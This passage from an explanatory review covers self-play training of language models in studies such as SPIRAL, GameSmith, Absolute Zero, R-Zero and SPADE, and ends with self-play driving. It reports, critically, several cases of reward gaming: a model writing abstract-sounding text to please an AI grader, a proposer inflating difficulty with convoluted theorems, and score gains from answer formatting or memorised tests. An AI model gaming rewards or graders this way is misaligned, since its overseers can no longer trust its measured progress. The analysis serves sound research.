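Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which began with no skills, a language model has many before it plays any games, because its first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call a model that has had only this training a base model. If a base model gets better at mathematics after playing simple games, the games may have taught it something new or brought out something it had already learned from text.

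### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Either player can then bet another chip, and the other has to match the bet or fold. In the negotiation game, the players trade resources such as wood and gold, which they value differently.

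The same model plays both sides. On each turn, its prompt describes the game so far and which player it is, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Each player gets a reward only at the end of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winner's text and less likely to produce the loser's.

Some seats are easier to win from than others, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average b of the results for each game and seat. After each game they update it to 0.95b + 0.05R, and the model learns from the difference

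A = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. If a win scores 1, subtracting each player's own average makes a win worth 0.6 to the first player and 1.4 to the second, who is less expected to win. A single average over both players would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so subtracting it wouldn't correct for the advantage of moving first.

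Without these separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of training. With the baselines, its responses stayed long and its scores rose.

Liu and colleagues blame the collapse on noisy updates, and their measurements of the updates support this. The baselines preserved the model's reasoning, but the games may also have made reasoning easy to lose because they didn't require much of it. A single hand of Kuhn poker has only twelve situations where a player must make a decision, so a player could store a response to each. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, stored responses beat search when there are so few situations.

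### From poker to mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a test covering many subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are the average scores over the eight tests:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play on three games |
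|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains transferred to tasks that look nothing like the games. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, and adding the other two games raised it by only another 1.1 points.

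The last two models in the table had already received further training, one in following instructions and the other in reasoning, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues point out that even such models benefit. But the small gains also suggest that ordinary further training had already provided most of the benefit of training on the games.

To find out what transferred, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models went through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call for it. These patterns became more common during training, but a base model could have learned to work case by case from the many such proofs in its pretraining text.

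### Opponents that don't change

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never improved. Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed. Against fixed language models, the learner improved at first, then levelled off, and gained less on the reasoning tests than it did from self-play.

They draw the same conclusion from the win rates. The learner's win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, which they interpret as exploiting the opponent's habits. In self-play, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, and they take this as a sign of continued learning. The self-play win rates are weak support for that because, as in Ann and Ben's games, an even record is not evidence of improvement. The reasoning tests are better evidence that self-play did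 more than a fixed opponent could.

Skills transferred unevenly between the games. Liu and colleagues trained a specialist model on each game and tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The poker specialist won 31.0% of its games of tic-tac-toe, compared with 17.5% for the base model. But the negotiation specialist won 16.8% of its poker games, below the base model's 21.5%. A model trained on all three games averaged 59.5% over those games and three unfamiliar ones, while the best specialist averaged 52.9%.

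Part of this improvement may have little to do with strategy. A player that moved at random won 24.5% of games at tic-tac-toe and 31.3% at poker, more than the base model did at either, so the base model was probably losing many games through illegal or improperly stated moves. Any training that fixed this would have helped. An instruction-tuned model that had no training on these games averaged 57.6%, almost as much as the model trained on all three. In one of the unfamiliar games, a dice game with a lot of luck, every trained model beat Gemini at least 97% of the time, so Gemini was probably getting something basic wrong.

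### Twenty-nine families of games

A model soon has little left to learn from a game that settles as quickly as tic-tac-toe. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model invent more games. The model wrote each game's rules and then its code, filling in a template that fixed how the game gives out rewards and hides information. A model from a different family wrote its own version from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. This left 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three made 29 game families. The researchers changed the rules, size and notation of these games to create 336 variants.

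Training had two stages. Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller models then played against themselves. Li and colleagues also had some models imitate Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning problems or on SPIRAL's three games, with the same amount of text. They averaged the scores over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects:

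| Model | Before | Imitation on non-game problems | Imitation on SPIRAL's games | Imitation on all 29 families | Self-play afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |

Most of Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement came from copying the reasoning of a larger, stronger model. Imitation added 17.0 points, while self-play added only 2.4. The imitation stage isn't an arms race, because the larger model doesn't learn while it plays. Most of the gain doesn't depend on games either, since imitation on ordinary problems added 15.3 points.

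Self-play also used far more compute. Dividing the researchers' totals by the number of runs gives about 760 GPU-hours per self-play run and about 22 per imitation run. The researchers also chose which saved version of each self-play model to report but tested the imitation models at the end of training, which may slightly inflate self-play's results.

Even the 2.4-point gain depended on a better baseline. With SPIRAL's running averages, self-play took Qwen3-4B-Base only from 62.5% to 62.7%. When there are hundreds of variants, each comes up too rarely for those averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead played each chosen variant five times per step. The baseline for each play combined the average result of the other four with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's seat. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

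The games did have some advantages over ordinary problems. They needed no human answers, and training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 45.7%, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the games helped more with mathematics because many of the card and negotiation games use arithmetic for scoring.

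Variety helped as well. When Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games the same but drew them from 23 families instead of 4, the average after imitation rose from 59.1% to 63.5%. Adding records from the same 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000. Varied tasks also helped XLand's agents to generalise. But Li and colleagues' models were only imitating, so their result is evidence for variety and provides little evidence about competition.

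The new games also kept self-play from settling into draws as quickly. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from about 10% at the start of training to between 25% and 31% at the end, but on the larger collection they never rose above about 15%. Li and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 54 variants it hadn't trained on, against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7% of the best-of-three series after imitation training and 42.5% after self-play, so self-play made it only slightly better at unfamiliar variants.

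Mistral-Nemo gained much less from games than the other models did. Training on SPIRAL's three games, which helped other models, left it slightly worse than before, while training on ordinary problems added 10.6 points. Imitation on all 29 families improved its average, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 32.2% to 20.1%.

### Rewarding reasoning that transfers

A model can win at poker by working out its expected winnings or by remembering that a king beats a queen, and SPIRAL rewards both equally. Only the first is any use in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. They had GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning, and replaced SPIRAL's A with

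A·φ + 0.2·ψ

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The instructions given to GPT-4 suggest testing this by replacing words like "king" with "option A" and checking whether the reasoning still makes sense. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn.

Suppose two players each win a game with A = 0.8. The first relied on a rule about kings and scored φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, so its win counts for only 0.08. The second reasoned more abstractly, comparing every case, and scored φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.5, so its win counts for 0.82. But φ multiplies losses too. If A is −1.2, the second player's loss counts for −1.08 before the ψ term, and the first player's for only −0.12. The first term therefore makes the model learn mostly from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it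 won or lost, rather than rewarding abstract reasoning itself.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games and compared the result with their own rerun of SPIRAL. Their results on the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used average 33.1% for the base model, 37.5% for SPIRAL, 40.8% with φ alone and 43.3% with both scores. The trained model also solved 77.9% of a set of programming problems, up from 67.9%.

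Both scores seem to help, but the comparison is fragile. SPIRAL gained only 4.4 points in this rerun, compared with 10.5 in the original study, and the full method scored slightly below SPIRAL's original result. Some of the largest improvements also come from only a few problems. For example, the score on one mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more problems out of 30.

Another risk is that the model learned to sound abstract. In one poker hand, the trained model held a king, the best possible card, and wrote about zero-sum games, rational players and when bluffing works, none of which it needed to choose its move. Human judges rated its reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, but they were looking for the same qualities that GPT-4 had rewarded. The mathematics scores are more convincing because abstract-sounding language alone wouldn't raise them.

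### New skill or old

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. A more mundane possibility is that they learn to write their answers where the test requires them. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on mathematics, but it is also relevant to models trained on games.

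Programs usually grade tests by finding the answer in a model's text, often inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. In the game studies, the models learned to put their moves in the same kind of box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after training on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Common grading programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. A fairer program, which also accepted sentences like "The correct answer is B", measured a gain of only 4.0 points on the same outputs, so 82% of the original gain came from how the models formatted their answers.

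Format probably explains less of SPIRAL's gain. Six of its eight tests are in mathematics, where the base models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all the answers that the fairer program could read. But measurement is clearly a problem. On one standard mathematics test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% in Liu and colleagues' study, 65.8% in Feng and colleagues' and 63.2% in Li and colleagues'. That ten-point range is more than twice SPIRAL's gain of 4.8 points on the same test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below the official ones.

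Li and colleagues tried to test the format explanation by deleting the reasoning from their game records and keeping only the boxed moves. Qwen3-4B-Base then fell to 28.8%, far below where it had started, so practice at boxing moves is not enough. But the model had also learned to answer immediately, without reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much a better format helps a model that still reasons.

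The evidence that training brings out existing abilities is stronger. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then made the untrained model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, and its score rose to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. When they also used the trained model's next word wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time, the untrained model reached 18.4%, so changing a small share of its words produced most of the gain.

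Zhang and colleagues also cite findings that base models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem only 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises this rate to 50% is very useful, but the base model could already find the solution. Giving game-trained models and their base models hundreds of attempts at each problem would be a good way to test whether training on games makes new problems solvable.

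Some models improve even when their rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model could complete over half of the test problems when given the first 60% of each, so it may have memorised much of the test. The game studies rely heavily on Qwen models, so their results should be read with caution. However, Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8.0 points in SPIRAL. SPIRAL's training also collapsed against a random opponent, so not every source of reward was enough.

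Memorisation of test questions can't explain all such gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its early training. Two versions each solved 3.5% of the problems at first. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Later versions sometimes improved greatly even with random rewards. A model can therefore have abilities that its score doesn't yet reflect, which might also explain why Mistral-Nemo and the Qwen models got such different results from the same games.

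*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training models on artificial logic problems. Models that imitated correct proofs learned to solve the problems but didn't improve on other reasoning tests. Models given rewards unrelated to correctness didn't improve on those tests either. Only models rewarded for correct answers did, so neither format nor practice alone explains the gains. However, these rewards could still have worked by selecting good habits that the model already had.

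A chess experiment suggests a limit to what this kind of training can add. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models according to how highly a chess network rated their moves. All the models levelled off far below expert strength, apparently because they had learned too little about chess in pretraining. AlphaZero developed its skill from nothing through self-play, but it played millions of games. SPIRAL trained on about 51,000 samples, very few for learning from scratch.

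The most likely explanation is that the games mostly strengthened habits from pretraining, such as writing out more steps and checking each case, and that better formatting contributed some of the measured gain. Tic-tac-toe contains no algebra, so the models must have learned any algebra they use from another source. But a model that has learned when to check another case has still become more capable, even if it had seen every step before.

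### Larger models

The trained models in the game studies have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for frontier models, the most capable ones. Frontier models have already had extensive training in reasoning, and simple games seem to add less to models that have had more of it. Gains from learning the answer format may also be smaller. Lyu found almost none in a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, because the untrained one already boxed its answers when asked. Most of GameSmith's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and a frontier model has no stronger model to imitate.

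Qwen3-8B-Base gained slightly more from self-play than Qwen3-4B-Base did, so size alone doesn't make self-play useless. A larger model may also have more unused ability for self-play to draw out. But Liu and colleagues found that gains levelled off in longer training, as they can when models write their own problems, and a frontier model would probably stop improving from tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker even sooner. It would need games with far too many situations to memorize responses for, and it is still unknown whether self-play on such games would improve its reasoning elsewhere.

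## Language models that set their own problems

GameSmith's collection of games stayed the same throughout training, so a language model could eventually have nothing left to learn from it. The model could instead write its own problems and make them harder as it improves. Researchers usually split the work between a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to solve them. PAIRED's designer and agent worked similarly, but the designer could only place walls in a maze, whereas a language model can write almost any problem that fits in a few paragraphs.

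### A proposer and a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play both roles, with the programming language Python as referee. Every problem has three parts: a short program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program and rejects it if it doesn't work.
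3. The solver sees part of the problem and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program.
4. Python checks the solver's answer, and training adjusts the model in both roles.

For example, a program might add up the squares of the numbers in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, the solver should answer 14. If it has to find a list that gives 14, it may need some trial and error.

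The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 1 − r if some attempts succeed and others fail, and 0 if they all succeed or all fail. This seems to favour the hardest problem that the solver can ever get right, but a very hard problem usually defeats every attempt and earns nothing. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability p of success, the proposer's average reward is

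(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average share of failures, and the second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer earns the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose this reward because a solver learns little from a problem that it always or never solves.

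Training on these problems, which were all about code, raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models that other researchers trained on expert-chosen coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more overall, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The mathematics gains show transfer from code, but most of the models were again from the Qwen family, so some of the gain may come from behaviour they had already learned.

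The trained models often wrote plans as comments in their code. When they had to find an input, they tried one after another in text until the output matched. A Llama model trained in the same way occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming, and they called for more work on safety.

### When agreement replaces a check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a model, a "Challenger" that proposes mathematics questions and a "Solver" that answers each one several times. Python can't check the answer to a question written in ordinary language, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one. With ten answers, the reward is 0.1 if nine agree, 0.5 if five agree and 0.2 if only two do.

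The solver's answers can also split because a question is badly worded. If the question is how many squares a chessboard has, the solver might answer 64 half the time, counting only the smallest squares, and 204 the other half, counting the larger squares they form as well. The question would earn the highest possible reward, and training would then teach the solver to prefer whichever answer it happened to give more often.

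This problem gets worse as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reports that the most common answer was correct 79% of the time in R-Zero's first round but only 63% by the third, judging by a stronger model's answers. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a variant in which the solver had to match the proposer's own answer. Between 56% and 81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first round, but only about 32% to 39% were by the fifth. Over these five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter solver's average on six mathematics tests rose only from 38.9% to 39.4%.

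### Beyond the base model's reach

Better scores don't necessarily mean that a model can solve new kinds of problem. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared Absolute Zero's models with their base models, varying the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the base models' lead was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that training reduced what the models could solve.

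Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what self-play can achieve, arguing on theoretical grounds that training can't reach solutions the base model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this argument rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The practical limit is the number of attempts that can be made during training. A solver that finds a proof once in a million attempts will almost never find it in eight, but practice on easier, related problems might raise its chances to one in a hundred.

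Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, provide some evidence that this works. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and gave it 3,323 theorems to prove. For each unproved theorem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the theorems unsolved after 4 million generations. Self-play solved almost a tenth of these in 8 million generations.

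Bailey and colleagues chose those theorems because ordinary training had failed on them, so another ordinary run, especially a longer one, might have solved a few too. Their model eventually proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model, but the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while theirs had used about 1,900 generations per theorem. They counted a theorem as solved if their model proved it at any point in training, and they didn't test the model on new theorems. Still, it made steady progress on problems that ordinary training hadn't solved, which suggests that a proposer can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice.

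### Problems that only look hard

A chess player has to play good chess to remain a difficult opponent, but a proposer can make a problem harder just by making it messier.

Bailey and colleagues observed this in long training runs where the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. Eventually, over 80% of the proposer's theorems had "or" in their conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. The solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving just one of the three, so such a theorem can be long and confusing but still solvable. The proposer produced far more solvable problems than before, but they didn't help the solver with the original theorems.

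The remedy was a "Guide", a copy of the starting model that scores each problem for clarity and relevance to the theorem it should help with. The proposer's reward is multiplied by this score. Suppose the solver proves a convoluted theorem a quarter of the time and a clear one half the time. Without the Guide, the proposer's reward is 0.75 for the convoluted theorem and 0.5 for the clear one. If the Guide scores them 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards become 0.15 and 0.45, so the proposer gets more for the clear theorem.

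With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the originals. But when Bailey and colleagues extrapolated the training curves, they estimated that the model would eventually solve 67.1% of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, since they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The Guide also relied on human judgement, because the researchers had read many generated problems and written its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

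Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. With neither this nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the unsolved theorems but never learned did better, until the solver mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. Letting the proposer learn improved results further, even without the Guide, so an adapting opponent helps.

The solver can also stall the contest. When Bailey and colleagues used a different training method, the solver began to give nearly the same answer every time, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer received no reward in either case. The chase between simulated predators and prey could fail in the same way when one side always won.

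### Old skills in new words

R-Zero penalizes its proposer for writing similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within one batch. The penalty can therefore miss questions that are worded differently but require the same equations. For example, finding how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm with 20 heads and 56 legs takes the same two equations as finding how many motorcycles and cars are in a car park with 20 vehicles and 56 wheels.

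In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge how often R-Zero's new questions duplicated old ones. The share judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even as R-Zero's own penalty for repetition fell. A 4-billion-parameter solver's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to translate every question into a short program with generic names, so that rabbits and cars both become "x", and compare the programs. The proposer loses reward if a question resembles others in its batch or in an archive of questions from earlier rounds. The solver also practises on some archived questions to avoid forgetting old skills. With these changes, the solver's score rose in all five rounds, to 52.6%. It reached 49.6% without the archive penalty and 50.5% without the program comparison. With both,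 GPT-4o still judged 53% of the last round's questions to be duplicates.

Li and colleagues also ran a kind of time-shift test, with solvers and questions from different rounds:

| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver after round 3 | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

Later questions were harder for every solver, and later solvers did better on every set. This is escalation, although it lasted only five rounds and each set had only 200 questions.

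Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all the narrowing in the problems R-Zero's proposer wrote happened between the first and second rounds. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random selection of tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch. If the proposer relies on one template, parts of that template will repeatedly be blocked, and it will have to write something else.

Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's final average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The same setting lowered a 4-billion-parameter solver's average from 38.3% to 36.5%, but blocking only 15% raised it to 39.3%. The smaller model probably couldn't find good substitutes for so many missing words. The benefit also depended on the proposer and solver being well matched. With an 8-billion-parameter proposer and a 4-billion-parameter solver, blocking vocabulary made the results worse.

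Blocking words made the proposer's answers slightly less accurate, so Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions separately. They kept only those whose answers a stronger model confirmed and trained a new model on them. The new model averaged 41.3% when trained on questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2% when trained on ordinary ones, so the greater variety was useful in itself. The larger solver also scored higher than R-Zero's by 10.1 points on general reasoning and 5.0 points on medical questions, but 4.5 points lower on a test of common sense. The proposer did not get better at solving problems.

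### Running out of things to learn

A proposer may also reach a point where its new problems contain almost nothing that the solver hasn't already seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure this with a small language model that they train on the questions and answers from the previous round. They then calculate

C = L(new round) − L(previous round)

L is the small model's average prediction error on a round's text. If L is 1.5 for the previous round and 1.8 for the new one, C is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns that the previous one didn't. If C is close to zero, the new round is much like the previous one.

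In a 15-round run of R-Zero, C reached zero in round 3, and the solver's accuracy peaked one round later. The decline after that was severe:

| | Round 4 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in one attempt | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Problems solved in eight attempts | 75.4% | 55.6% |
| Different correct solutions per problem, in eight attempts | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The solver increasingly trained on its own confident answers, which made it repeat itself. Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds, and all six eventually declined. One was Absolute Zero, which has reliable answers, so reliable answers don't prevent the decline. Another was R-Diverse, which had still been improving when Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds.

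Wang and colleagues propose stopping training when C stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. This prevents the decline but doesn't produce further improvement. It raised the six methods' average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below what choosing the best round in hindsight would have achieved.

Their measure can also be misleading. C compares each round only with the one before, so a proposer that alternated between two kinds of problem could seem to offer something new every time. Nonsense would also score highly because it is hard to predict, even though it teaches the solver nothing.

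### Giving the proposer a separate opponent

In Absolute Zero, one network both writes and solves the problems, so it can settle on problems that suit it in both roles. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) found that by step 100 its version of Absolute Zero was writing programs as trivial as one that multiplies a number by three. Chae and colleagues had instead found that problems became harder during training. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. *PopuLoRA*, for example, trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

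PopuLoRA uses four proposers and four solvers, which share one unchanging model but each have their own adapter. A rating system favours evenly matched pairs, much as some of AlphaStar's training did. Every ten steps, PopuLoRA replaces the weakest proposer and the weakest solver with altered copies or mixtures of stronger ones.

The proposers' programs became longer and more complex over 200 steps, and the solvers' success rates went up and down instead of levelling off. Neither is good evidence of progress. Success rates can also go up and down in rock-paper-scissors, where players can keep changing strategy without improving, and Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote ever more complex theorems from which the solver learned nothing. The results on outside tests are more convincing. The population averaged 38.2% in mathematics, compared with 34.1% for the single model, and scored 27.0% on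 recent competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3%.

Each adapter had as much training as the single model, so the population used more computation. But even one proposer and one solver with separate adapters avoided the collapse and beat the single model on most tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the roles rather than from a large population. Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't run the contest for more than 200 steps, so it might still have stalled later.

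### What an adapting opponent doesn't supply

The proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero adapted to their solvers throughout training, but progress still stalled, so an adapting opponent alone doesn't keep a contest open-ended. Self-play also needs a reliable check on answers, because otherwise the solver learns mistakes. If the proposer gets no new material, it keeps returning to familiar material, and the solver no longer meets new situations, which is the first step towards general ability. After the solver's self-generated problems had stopped helping, Wang and colleagues raised its mathematics average by another 2.1 points by adding outside problems similar to those it got wrong.

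*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplies both. Its model writes whole environments as Python programs, including the rules, the score and what happens after each action, and then learns to act in them. For new ideas, it reads samples from 15,000 documents about mathematics and science. It also sees some of its earlier environments that were hard but solvable, and can write variations on them.

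The model also writes a hint for each environment. Part of its reward as a designer is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This difference is near zero if the environment is trivial or impossible, since a hint can't help much in either case. The difference estimates the regret used in PAIRED, but doesn't require a second agent. The rest of the reward is for environments that the agent wins about half the time.

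Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 400 steps and compared its average score on eight outside tests with those of several reduced versions:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2% |
| Full SPADE | 58.3% |
| Without the documents | 53.5% |
| Without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2% |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0% |
| With the documents, but without designer training or memory | 40.5% |

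Without the documents, the designer once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. But variety alone wasn't enough, since the version in the last row produced environments as varied as full SPADE's and still left the model worse than before training. That version lacked both the memory and the designer's training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The fixed environments from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, helped at first, but the agent's scores peaked around step 175 and then fell.

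The gains transferred unevenly. The model improved by about 6 to 18 points on four kinds of reasoning puzzle, by 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and by 4.1 on programming, but by only about one point on competition mathematics. In a separate experiment, designing environments with simulated software tools raised its score on one test of tool use from 62.0% to 75.9%.

The agent also changed how it worked. In the episodes that Liu and colleagues describe, it at first tried to derive the whole answer in advance and couldn't recover when the environment rejected it. By step 300, it tested a few actions and worked out the answer from the results. This is a kind of learning within a single episode, but a few selected episodes aren't enough to tell how common it was.

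SPADE's designer can't write an environment more complex than its own model can express. The designer also writes the program that scores the agent, so an error in that program could reward the wrong behaviour. Even late in training, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments, and the others were mostly too easy or too hard for it to learn much.

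## Working services that face an adversary

SPADE's model had to invent its own tasks, but a working service already has one. A driving program must reach its destination without hitting anything, and a fraud detector must stop thieves without blocking customers. Some services train against simulated opponents before release, while others face, every day, real opponents who can change their methods at any time.

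### Traffic made of copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving program trained at Apple entirely by self-play. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, and a single network with six million parameters controls them all. Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking.

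The weights on these rewards vary randomly from car to car, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. When the network controls a car, it receives that car's weights but not anyone else's, so it has to handle drivers whose habits it can't observe. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. It cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

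The researchers then tested the network on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded traffic. The network had trained on only eight artificial maps and no human driving data, yet it beat the best specialist program on each benchmark. The benchmarks also score driving differently. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is almost as heavy as the penalty for hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all.

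This is good evidence of robustness across opponents, because the other cars in these tests followed hand-written rules that the network had never encountered. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the network's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

In a separate simulation, the network drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 per police-reported crash. This comparison unfairly favours the network because every other driver in the simulation was a careful copy of it, and the simulator supplied the positions and speeds that a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

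The network also seems to plan. It has no search module, but it took another route when the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead. A stored rule like "turn off if the lane ahead is blocked" could produce the same behaviour. Jenner and colleagues looked inside Leela for a planning procedure, but nobody did the same for this network.

Both drivers lose in a crash, so driving isn't a pure arms race. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play came in zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. Agents whose interests partly align can settle on conventions that drivers they haven't trained with don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents trained purely by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

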